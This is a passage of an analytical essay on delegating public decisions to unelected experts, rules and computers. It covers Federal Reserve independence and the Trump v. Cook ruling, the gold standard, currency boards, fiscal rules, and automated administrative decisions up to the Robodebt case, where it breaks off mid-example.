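Tucker adds that the legislature must be able to oversee the agency, and that the law must set out the agency's powers and procedures, how it will explain itself, and what happens when it reaches the limits of its authority in an emergency. Expertise alone does not justify delegation, because an elected minister can take expert advice and still make the decision.

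In his 1997 article *Is Government Too Political?*, Blinder pointed out that tax policy is also technical, takes years to work and suffers from politicians' short horizons. If those are good reasons to let unelected experts set interest rates, it is hard to see why elected politicians should still set taxes. Under Tucker's fifth test, they should because taxation is largely about who pays, and people disagree about that permanently.

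Changes in interest rates create winners and losers. A rise helps savers, hurts people with mortgages and puts some people out of work. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks bought bonds on a vast scale, which raised the prices of financial assets that mostly belong to the rich. The Bank of England reported in 2012 that the top 5% of households held 40% of these assets. It added that most people would have been worse off without the purchases. That may well be true, but unelected officials still made a choice that greatly affected the distribution of wealth.

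The democratic objection is weakest when a bank like the Bank of England uses one interest rate to pursue a target that ministers set, because voters can blame ministers for the target and the bank for missing it. The objection grows stronger as a bank takes on more tasks, because officials then have to trade one aim against another. A bank's success can lead to more tasks, since a government is likely to keep giving more work to a delegate that is trusted and capable.

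### Two rulings on one day

Congress gave many American regulators a protection like the Fed's, letting the President dismiss their leaders only for a good reason. The Supreme Court had accepted such protections since *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. On 29 June 2026 it overruled that case for most agencies and made an exception for the Fed.

The first ruling concerned the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so he must be able to remove at will those who use it for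 him. The commission writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, and the majority considered all of this executive.

Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look doubtful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress had given these agencies broad powers on the understanding that no President would control them. The Court removed that condition but left the powers in place, as it did in *Chadha*. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned that where agencies can write new regulatory crimes, "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand" (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Officially Kills Precedent that Protected Agencies from a Vengeful President*). He doubted, as he had in *Learning Resources*, that Congress could take such powers back over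 a veto. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) predicts that lawyers may now argue that some of the powers are invalid without the protection.

The second case concerned Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, whose term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 Bill Pulte, the mortgage official whom Trump later chose to lead the intelligence agencies, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. The letter said she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour Trump demanded her resignation, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. Cook denies the accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her. Trump had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates (Rugaber 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

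By law, the President may remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the government argued that courts could not review the President's view of what counts as cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was enough, and that no court could keep Cook in office while the case continued. Roberts and four other Supreme Court justices rejected all three arguments because each would have let a President remove governors more or less at will. They required "a substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise a President could use any mistake, however old, as a pretext for removal, and a governor who knew this would have it in mind when voting on interest rates.

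The majority ruled for Cook because Trump had not followed a fair procedure, without deciding whether the accusation against her met that threshold. A governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Written submissions may be enough, and Trump was free to try again to remove her.

Roberts also upheld the Fed's protection under the Constitution, although the government had not challenged it. He relied on the history of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which answered mainly to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the first, feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit. An earlier Congress had printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that, as Roberts put it, it had to "tie its own hands". This reasoning resembles Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding policymakers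 to rules.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook*. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. In *Slaughter* the Court had said that any agency that enforces a law against private parties uses executive power and must answer to the President. The Fed does this when it regulates banks. Barrett asked whether all its regulatory powers were close enough to monetary policy to qualify for the exception, and whether history might allow other exceptions. She also thought the Court should not have decided a constitutional question that the parties had not argued.

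Her criticism is hard to answer on the Court's own terms. The early banks were much less like regulators than the Fed is, and the President could remove the five directors he appointed to the second bank. The time-inconsistency argument would be a better reason to treat monetary policy differently, because the temptation in monetary policy depends on surprising the public, which is not true of most regulation. But the majority had no obvious place for that argument, because *Slaughter* depends on what kind of power an agency uses, not on why Congress wanted to insulate it.

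Justice Clarence Thomas stated the democratic objection most simply. He would have preferred not to reach the constitutional question, but thought the protection was invalid under *Slaughter* because the framers chose government by the people over government by experts. He wrote that if independence is good policy, the Court's quarrel is with the Constitution. Tucker would presumably reply that elected legislators chose this arrangement and can repeal it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Congress could define "cause" more closely, specify a procedure or drop the protection altogether.

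### The second attempt to remove Cook

On the day of the ruling, Trump said he had lost only on procedure and would act at once, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*. By early August the White House was demanding a response from Cook, ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026) reported. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to question her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). President William Howard Taft had used a committee with that name when he considered dismissing two customs officials, and Roberts had mentioned Taft's committee as more than the law required.

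The committee has three members: Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Keith Sonderling, his choice for labour secretary; and Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Cook's lawyers called the committee biased and said in a mid-November letter that she would not appear (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The administration had already warned that it might proceed without her and count her absence against her.

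The White House moved Cook's hearing from early November to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). The committee will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss her, but Trump will decide. A hearing before the President's own appointees gives a governor little protection by itself, so if Trump fires Cook again, much will depend on how closely judges examine his reasons.

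## The gold standard, currency boards and fiscal rules

Federal Reserve officials vote on interest rates, so President Trump could try to remove one of them, Lisa Cook. If a government binds itself to a rule instead, there is no official to dismiss. The retired teacher does this on a small scale if she drops her investment manager and tells her bank to pay her £1,000 from her savings every month. The bank only carries out her instruction. But she can cancel it at any time, so if she doesn't trust herself, she might choose an account with a penalty for early withdrawal. A bigger penalty makes her more likely to leave the savings alone, but it also costs her more if she suddenly needs the money for an operation.

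Governments have bound themselves this way on money and budgets. A gold standard or currency board limits how much money the state can issue, and a fiscal rule limits its deficit or debt. Older arguments for such rules stressed that they were impersonal and automatic. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, treat a rule as a way to bind later decisions, which makes it another answer to the time-inconsistency problem.

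### Gold, except in wartime

A country on the gold standard fixes the price of gold in its own currency and promises to buy and sell at that price without limit. Suppose a government prints notes to pay for a palace. Prices rise, gold at the old price becomes a bargain, and people exchange their notes for it at the central bank. The bank must then raise interest rates or withdraw notes before its gold runs out.

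Britain kept the same gold price from 1717 to 1931 apart from two long breaks, 1797 to 1821 and 1914 to 1925. Both began in wars, and Bordo and Kydland argue that this exception was part of the rule. If a war starts at time h and ends at time e, their version is:

z = 0 from h until e + d, and z = 1 at all other times

Here z is 1 when the country is on gold and 0 when it is off, and d is a recovery period of the same length after every war. A government that follows this rule can borrow heavily in wartime, because lenders expect it to repay them in gold later. If it chooses to stay off gold after e + d, it is using discretion.

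No British government wrote down d. When the Bank of England stopped paying out gold in 1797, under threat of a French invasion, people expected the suspension to last months. It lasted 24 years, and the Bank kept asking for more time after the war ended in 1815. Bordo and Kydland count these delays as discretion but think the eventual return at the old price matters more. That seems a little generous, since lenders had to guess for six years whether the exception had become permanent. Still, Parliament accepted falling prices to keep an old promise, and it did so again a century later.

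Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced Britain's second return to gold on 28 April 1925, at the pre-war rate of about $4.87 to the pound. The Bank had spent years pushing prices down to make that rate possible. The economist John Maynard Keynes opposed the decision. Unemployment among insured workers stayed around 10% for the rest of the decade. The new law required the Bank to sell gold, but only in bars of about 400 ounces, so the smallest purchase cost roughly £1,700. Few British households could afford to test the Bank's promise to exchange pounds for gold, though foreign banks could.

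### Leaving gold

In the summer of 1931, the collapse of Austria's largest bank spread panic to Germany and then London, which tested the Bank of England's duty to sell gold. Philip Snowden, by then Chancellor, told the Commons that Britain had lost more than £200 million in gold and foreign currency in two months, about £43 million of it in the last four days (Hansard, 1931). On Saturday 19 September the Bank asked ministers to relieve it of the duty. It stopped selling gold on the Monday, before Parliament had voted, and Snowden's bill protected it from legal liability for doing so.

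The Bank still had gold, but Snowden explained that foreigners' assets in London were worth far more than the reserve, so selling more gold would reward those who had trusted the pound least at the expense of those who had left their money in London. This judgement was reasonable, though the 1925 act did not require anyone to make it.

Snowden called the suspension temporary. In a speech published by the International Churchill Society (1925), Churchill had cited him as an urgent advocate of the return to gold. But Snowden's bill set no date for resuming gold sales, and Britain never returned to the gold standard. Bordo and Kydland suggest that what the authorities say can help distinguish a suspension from an abandonment, but anyone judging by Snowden's words in 1931 would have wrongly expected Britain to return.

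The countries that gave up gold early did better. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. They set both industrial production and the gold value of each currency at 100 in 1929 and fitted this line to the 1935 figures:

industrial production = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency

The line predicts production of about 113 for the pound, which had fallen to 59, and about 85 for the franc, which was still at 100. In France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which stayed on the gold standard longest, production was still below its 1929 level in 1935.

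Ten countries make a small sample, and recovery might have caused devaluation instead of the reverse. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came first in every case. They also think that whether a country devalued depended heavily on memories of the 1920s, when France had suffered an inflation that Britain had not. Their results suggest that part of each country's gain came at its neighbours' expense, though they argue that a coordinated devaluation would have helped everyone.

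Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke (2020), in *The Ends of 30 Big Depressions*, used far more data and found that leaving gold made people expect higher inflation, which lowered the real cost of borrowing. The American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024), which summarises the published version, notes that output kept falling in several countries after they left, so comparing output before and after is weak evidence of the effect of leaving. Stronger evidence comes from estimates of how five countries that left, including Sweden and Australia, would have fared had they stayed on gold. Ellison and colleagues point out that tying money to gold or the dollar had helped end the hyperinflations of the 1920s. A decade later, the same commitment made people expect prices to keep falling.

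### Three currency boards

A currency board backs the domestic currency with a foreign currency instead of gold. In the strictest version, the board issues a peso only when someone hands it a dollar, and withdraws the peso when it gives the dollar back. It cannot print money to lend to the government or to rescue a bank.

| | Argentina | Hong Kong | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 1991 | October 1983 | July 1997 |
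| Rate | 1 peso to the US dollar | 7.80 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, within a narrow band since 2005 | 1,000 old leva to the German mark, later 1.95583 new leva to the euro |
| Reason | Inflation of 27% a month | A currency panic over the territory's future | Inflation that passed 200% a month |
| Hardest test | Recession from 1998 | Asian financial crisis and years of falling prices | Slump after 2008 |
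| Result | Collapse in January 2002 | Still in use | Joined the euro at the same rate in January 2026 |

All three currency boards stopped the crises that had led to their creation. Argentina's inflation was in single digits by 1993, and its economy grew by nearly 6% a year from 1991 to 1998.

Hong Kong and Bulgaria later endured severe hardship to keep their exchange rates fixed. Hong Kong's consumer prices fell for more than five years, and unemployment passed 8% in 2003. Bulgaria's unemployment rate more than doubled between 2008 and 2013. But Hong Kong's government had large savings and almost no debt, and Bulgaria's government had cut its debt from around 100% of national income to below 15% by 2008. Investors had little reason to think that either would need to print money.

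Hong Kong's officials also used discretion when they thought the rule was in danger. In August 1998 they spent HK$118 billion on shares, which the currency rule did not require, to defeat speculators who were betting against the currency and the stock market together. The intervention worked, and the government later sold the shares at a profit, but officials had taken a large risk under a system that was supposed to work automatically.

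Argentina's board was looser from the start, because up to a third of its reserves could be the government's own dollar bonds. It also did not stop the government from borrowing, although supporters had expected the limit on printing money to force politicians to balance their budgets (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, 2003). The state borrowed abroad, then from local banks and pension funds. When those sources ran out, the central and provincial governments issued small bonds that people used like cash. By the end of 2001 these bonds equalled about 26% of the pesos in circulation.

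Congress had meanwhile given special powers to Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister who had introduced the rule ten years earlier. In April 2001 he used them to remove the limit on how much government debt could back the central bank's emergency lending. The bank never exceeded the old limit, but depositors could see that it now might do so.

### Debts in dollars

Suppose an Argentine shopkeeper earns 1,500 pesos a month and has a $500 monthly mortgage payment. At one peso to the dollar, the payment takes a third of her income. At 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the rate at the end of 2002, it would take 1,700 pesos, which is more than she earns. If enough people have debts like hers, devaluation will ruin them and then the banks that lent to them. Lenders know that a government will do almost anything to avoid this, so they have good reason to believe its promise to hold the exchange rate.

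Dollar debts made the promise believable, but the promise also caused those debts to grow. De la Torre and colleagues explain that officials could not discourage borrowing in dollars without suggesting that they expected a devaluation. The government avoided borrowing in pesos at home for the same reason. So the longer the rule lasted, the more damage ending it would do. De la Torre and colleagues compare the strategy to Hernán Cortés destroying his ships so that his men could not retreat.

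When the rule collapsed, the government converted dollar loans into pesos at one to one but bank deposits at 1.4 to one. This saved borrowers like the shopkeeper, but a bank that had lent out a depositor's dollar was now owed one peso and had to repay 1.4. The depositor lost too, because 1.4 pesos bought only about 41 cents at the end of 2002, before any adjustment for inflation. The state promised to compensate the banks with bonds, although it had just defaulted on its debt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had lent Argentina billions of dollars to defend the rate, later estimated that output fell 11% in 2002, bringing the total fall since 1998 to nearly 20%. Unemployment rose above 20%.

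The *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, considers the lack of an exit strategy the critical error in the IMF's decision to lend more in January 2001. Argentine officials refused to discuss alternatives. IMF staff had begun to consider them in 1999 but did not raise the subject, partly because they feared a leak might start a run. Even sensible planning for the end of a commitment looks like a threat to it when the commitment depends on everyone believing it is permanent.

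Bulgaria avoided this problem by replacing the lev with the euro at the exchange rate people already used, which left the value of debts and assets unchanged. Someone who owed €10,000 on the last day of the lev still owed €10,000 the next day, and debts in leva were converted at the same rate. But Bulgaria did not regain control of its money. It now has one vote among many at the European Central Bank, and leaving the euro would be much harder than leaving a currency board.

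### Automatic budget cuts

In 1985 the US Congress tried to stop itself from running deficits. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, named after three senators, set a ceiling on the deficit that would fall to zero by 1991. The act was meant to enforce the ceiling automatically:

1. The budget offices of the President and Congress estimated the coming year's deficit.
2. If it was more than $10 billion above the ceiling, they calculated the necessary cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security pensions and some other programmes were exempt.
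3. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, reviewed the estimates and reported the final figures.
4. The President had to order exactly those cuts.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not do this job, because it was part of executing the law and Congress could remove him. The act's defenders said his role was mechanical. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Court answered that he had to interpret the act and exercise judgement about facts, and that his conclusions bound the President.

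The Court did not forbid automatic cuts. It objected to who held the remaining judgement, and in 1987 Congress gave the final calculation to the President's budget office. It also raised the ceilings, because it was missing them (figures in billions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | Ceiling set in 1985 | Ceiling set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
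| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |

The law applied to the forecast deficit, so politicians could comply by changing the forecast. With revenues of about $1 trillion, a revenue forecast 2% too high hid a $20 billion shortfall. Congress also moved a military payday by a few days so that the cost fell in the previous fiscal year. In 1990 Congress replaced the system with limits on spending, which it could control more directly than the deficit.

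The act may still have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5% of national income in 1986 to under 3% in 1989. Without the threat of cuts, Congress might have spent more. But economic growth also reduced the deficit, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

### Germany's debt brake

In 2009 Germany added a "debt brake" to its constitution, limiting the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of national income, or about €15 billion in an economy of €4.3 trillion. The structural deficit excludes borrowing that a recession causes. To calculate it, officials must estimate how much the economy would produce in normal conditions, which nobody can observe. For each percentage point by which they estimate output has fallen short of that level, the government may borrow roughly €9 billion more.

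The Bundestag can also suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control. This requires a majority of all its members and a repayment plan. The Bundestag suspended the limit from 2020 to 2022 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. The government moved €60 billion of unused borrowing authority, originally approved for the pandemic, into a climate fund. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the transfer. It held that the government had not adequately explained the connection with the pandemic and could not save emergency borrowing for later years. The government then had the Bundestag declare an emergency for 2023, when the year was almost over.

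In March 2025 the Bundestag loosened the debt brake itself. Defence spending above 1% of national income no longer counts towards the limit, and neither does a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate. The German states, which previously had to balance their structural budgets, may together borrow up to 0.35% of national income. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, led the change, although his party had campaigned on keeping the debt brake.

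The old Bundestag passed the amendment by 513 votes to 207, more than the required two-thirds, a week before the new members took their seats. In the February election, the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left party had together won more than a third of the new seats, enough to block any amendment if they voted together. The timing was lawful, but it weakens the claim that a two-thirds rule makes politicians seek wide agreement. Sweden's protection for the gold standard before 1914, which Bordo and Kydland describe, would have prevented this manoeuvre because it required parliament to make the same decision twice, with an election in between.

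Germany's amendment was easier to make and caused nothing like Argentina's collapse, because households had not taken on debts that depended on the old limit. Rising military danger and decaying railways were serious reasons to borrow, so the amendment may have been good policy. Still, it shows that a constitutional limit can hold for years against ordinary pressure and then be loosened when the main parties agree that it does too much harm.

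### Who may use the exception

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) analyzes how hard it should be to break a commitment. In its model, the government appoints an inflation-averse central banker, as in Rogoff's model, but can override the banker at a fixed cost. Suppose the cost is 5. After a small shock, the government would gain 3 by overriding, so it leaves the banker alone. After a large shock, it would gain 9, but the banker foresees this and adjusts policy until the gain is no more than 5, so the government never has to override. Without the cost, appointing the banker would not commit the government to anything, but the government needs the power to override so that it can make the banker respond to a disaster.

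In this model the government bears the penalty for breaking its own commitment, but in Argentina much of the penalty fell on depositors and workers. Such a penalty may still deter a government that cares about them or fears losing their votes. But it is a cruel way to make a promise credible, and it gives a desperate minister a reason to gamble on one more rescue.

An escape clause must also specify who decides that its conditions exist. War is a good condition because everyone can see whether there is one, but a rule with only that exception doesn't cover a banking panic like the one in 1931. Bordo and Kydland warn against adding many more exceptions, since the public may then doubt that the government intends to keep the rule. Germany's exception for an "unusual emergency" covers almost anything, and the majority that declares the emergency is usually the one that wants to spend the money.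 In Rome, by contrast, the Senate and consuls had to give the emergency power to someone else.

A court can act as an outside judge, but the German ruling came almost two years after the government moved the €60 billion. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, official figures showing a recession, or forecasts of one, instead triggered a vote in Congress on suspending the cuts. This made it harder to invent a recession, but Congress, which the rule was supposed to restrain, still made the final decision.

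A narrower exception has the best record. In the banking panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the British government let the Bank of England issue more notes than the law allowed, while the Bank kept exchanging notes for gold. Each time, the panic eased and the Bank soon withdrew any extra notes. The government had suspended the limit on issuing notes but kept the more important promise to redeem them, which anyone could check by asking for gold.

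### The judgement left over

A computer could now calculate the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings cuts in seconds, but it would still need a growth forecast, a list of exempt programmes and an interpretation of any unclear wording in the act. Whoever supplies these has much of the discretion that the Court found the Comptroller General had. If an AI system chooses the forecast, Congress has delegated discretion to it, even if the statute describes only a formula.

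Lawmakers can reduce this discretion by fixing the forecasting method before anyone knows its results, and by publishing the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Even a bad method would then be hard to exploit, although officials would need some way to correct it.

Those precautions do not help decide when to stop following a rule. In September 1931 the Bank of England understood its duty to sell gold and still had gold to sell. A system that applied the 1925 act exactly would have kept selling until the gold ran out, unless somebody had the authority to stop it.

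## Automated decisions in administrative law

Officials apply rules to people millions of times a year, and administrative law governs how they do it. Judges have long had to settle who may decide on someone else's behalf, and how far a decision-maker may rely on a rule instead of considering the individual case. Both questions have come up again now that computers make or recommend many of these decisions.

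### Deciding in person

In common-law countries, a person given discretion by statute must normally exercise it personally. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), an English court held that the suspension of several London dockers was void because a port manager had ordered it. The power to discipline dockers belonged to a local board, which had no authority to delegate it.

If courts applied this rule against subdelegation strictly, government could not function. During the Second World War, an official requisitioned a factory owned by Carltona Ltd in the name of a minister who had never looked at the case. Carltona challenged the requisition in court and lost in 1943. Lord Greene explained, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) quotes, that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".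 Under the Carltona principle, the official's decision counts as the minister's own. Lawyers usually call the official the minister's alter ego rather than a delegate, according to the textbook chapter *The grounds of challenge*. This fiction is tolerable because the minister can instruct the official and must answer to Parliament for the official's actions.

Statutes rarely say whether others may exercise a minister's power on the minister's behalf, as Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* points out, so judges have to infer whether Parliament intended to allow it. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. The law allowed this where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism, but there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered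 the case. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that he had to do so personally, and it overturned Adams's convictions for trying to escape. The judges considered the structure and wording of the legislation and the gravity of the consequences. They also noted that a later Secretary of State had considered every such order himself, so the number of orders did not justify leaving the decision to others.

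A decision-maker can also give up discretion without handing it to anyone, by following a policy so rigidly that no argument could change the result, which lawyers call fettering. The British Board of Trade, which could give grants for industrial equipment, refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it was refused a grant. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970, because a body that handles many applications may have a policy as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

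The two rules can overlap. In another case from 1970, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. A judge quashed one such refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had signed it. An office that always follows a computer's recommendation could be challenged on the same ground.

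### One benefit claim

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Claimants may earn $100 without losing any of it, and every further dollar they earn reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A shop worker earned $300 last fortnight, so she gets:

500 − 0.5 × (300 − 100) = $400

Anyone who knows a person's earnings and the rules must reach the same figure. Calculating it is execution, and a computer can do it without taking over any discretion.

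Now suppose the office discovers that it overpaid her by $1,000 last year, and the law lets it waive a debt if repayment would cause "serious hardship". She has $1,200 in savings, but her daughter needs dental treatment. One official might waive the debt and another might let her repay it over two years, and both could be acting lawfully.

The office could buy a program that scores each hardship request from 0 to 100, based on how officials decided earlier ones. Staff still sign every decision and may treat a score of 70 as a guide. But if they waive debts at 71 and refuse at 69 without reading the letter about the dentist, the score determines the outcome.

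*Automated decision-making*, an Australian Senate committee report, describes a range of roles for a program, which may make the decision, recommend one, guide an official through the law, or establish some of the facts. Even establishing facts can determine the outcome. In the calculation above, the result depends on the earnings figure, so if the program gets that figure wrong and nobody checks it, the result will be wrong too.

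### Germany's line and the EU's

German law explicitly separates calculation from judgement. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, dates from 2017. It lets a machine issue a decision entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". Discretion concerns what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to waive a debt. A margin of judgement concerns whether a condition is met at all, where courts leave that assessment to the authority, as they do with exam marks. The shop worker's $400 would pass this test, but her hardship request would not.

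In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) cite only a few uses so far, such as notices of the broadcasting fee and vehicle registrations. They also note that the section allows automation of some decisions that a simple program can't make. A phrase like "prevailing public interest" may leave an authority no discretion, because a court can decide afresh what it means, but the phrase is very hard to translate into code.

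The tax code is more flexible. A computer may assess someone's tax unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. The reason may be a warning from the office's risk-management software, a random check, or a request the taxpayer makes in a special section of the return. Allowing such requests is a simple and sensible safeguard, since taxpayers usually know about their unusual circumstances before the software detects them.

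Section 35a is weaker than it looks, because other laws can depart from it. Bavaria's digital act of 2022 requires regular checks of the algorithms and a way for people to get advice and a hearing offline, instead of banning the automation of discretion. Scholars also think that a decision issued by a machine without the necessary legal basis is usually unlawful but not void, and that a court may sometimes disregard the error. Above all, the section covers only full automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that German law places few limits on programs that only recommend decisions, and authorities already use them widely.

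Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, can apply to some of those programs. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a government can still automate such decisions if it passes a law with those safeguards first.

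The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee sign whatever the computer produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. An applicant whom a bank had turned down wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not count as having made the decision and the bank could not explain the score.

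Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's objection that the court replaced a clear test, whether a human took part, with an uncertain one, how much the human relied on the machine. An applicant may struggle to prove how a bank reached its decision. But the old test was clear mainly because a signature was enough to satisfy it, so a benefit office that automatically followed its hardship scores would have passed.

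### Whether a computer can decide

The Carltona principle is hard to extend to computers because it depends on officials who share the minister's authority and answer for how they use it. The British Parliament therefore used legislation, the Social Security Act 1998, to let computers make benefit decisions. An official must be responsible for operating the computer but does not have to look at each claim.

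The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then relaxed the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive information such as health data, which matters for disability benefits. The act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". That wording should cover decisions that an official signs without reading, though courts and regulators will have to decide how much involvement is meaningful.

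In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held, by two judges to one, that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and no official had gone through one. The office had sent the letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich in December 2014. Read naturally, it said that the office would accept a lump sum by 30 January 2015 in full settlement of his tax and interest. He paid, but the office then said that it had never decided to cancel the interest. The majority agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but still ruled for the office.

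Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), he accepted that the majority's test describes how people usually decide, but doubted that it is useful once computers can make complex decisions without any human thought. He seems right. The test saved the tax office from a mistake that favoured the taxpayer, but the same reasoning could hurt someone whom a machine wrongly refuses, because a court may have nothing to review if nobody made a decision. Australian social security law avoids the problem by treating a computer's decision as the departmental secretary's.

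German scholars have similarly debated whether an automated decision lacks the necessary declaration of intent. The best reply to this objection is that some German permits take effect because an office has missed its deadline. Nobody forms an intention in those cases either, but a statute makes the permits valid.

### Who specifies the objective

American lawyers approach automation partly through the nondelegation doctrine. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that the doctrine should not stop agencies from using machine learning, which they see as closer to a measuring instrument than to a new lawmaker. People have to specify the system's objective in mathematical terms, which makes it more precise than phrases the Supreme Court has accepted, such as "the public interest". They add that courts distrust private delegates because of their self-interest, which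 an algorithm lacks.

The argument can be tested on a benefit office. Suppose a program estimates the probability, p, that a claimant is not entitled to a payment. Let the cost of paying someone wrongly be 1 and the cost of refusing someone wrongly be w. Paying has an expected cost of p, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. The program minimises the expected cost if it refuses whenever:

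p > w / (1 + w)

| Cost of a wrongful refusal (w) | The program refuses if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A claimant with p = 80% gets nothing if w is 1 or 3 and gets paid if w is 9. The objective is precise in every row, but a typical benefits statute does not specify which row to use. A contractor who picks the value of w has made the policy. Coglianese and Lehr show that the machine must have a precise objective, but the nondelegation doctrine also requires that the guidance come from Congress.

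They could reply that agencies fill gaps in statutes all the time, and that caseworkers already weigh the two errors silently and inconsistently. This reply is strong if a responsible official chooses w and publishes it, because the public can then see a choice that was hidden before. The official, rather than the software, would then also need authority from the statute.

That authority is often broad. McLaughlin and Scacchi, in *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI*, describe a database of more than 56,000 delegations behind federal regulations, which a Google model sorted into specific and general. The model was about 94% accurate and classed 37% of the delegations as general. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which runs the project, campaigns against broad delegation, but even if the 37% figure is only roughly right, it suggests that agencies would often have to write the objective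 themselves.

The argument fits newer systems such as language models less well, because an agency gives them their task in ordinary words. Developers train these models on a mathematical objective, but that objective is to predict text and produce answers that raters prefer, and it has no connection to benefits law. If the agency tells a model to treat claimants "fairly", that instruction is as vague as a statute that says the same.

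Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that allocating welfare or determining someone's legal status is an act of rule, whatever tool the state uses, and that representative institutions should authorise it first. They would also let local communities reject algorithmic systems and let individuals refuse to submit to some of them without showing actual harm, which could make a national benefit scheme very hard to run. Their basic demand for lawful authority is much more modest, but a large automated scheme in Australia did not meet it.

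### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. The system spread each total evenly over the period and compared the average with the income the person had declared at the time. If the two differed, the person had to go online and explain. If they did not respond, or only confirmed that the total was correct, the system used the average to calculate a debt.

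The shop worker from the earlier example earns $2,000 a fortnight in the first half of a year, $26,000 in all, and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and receives the full $500 benefit for 13 fortnights.

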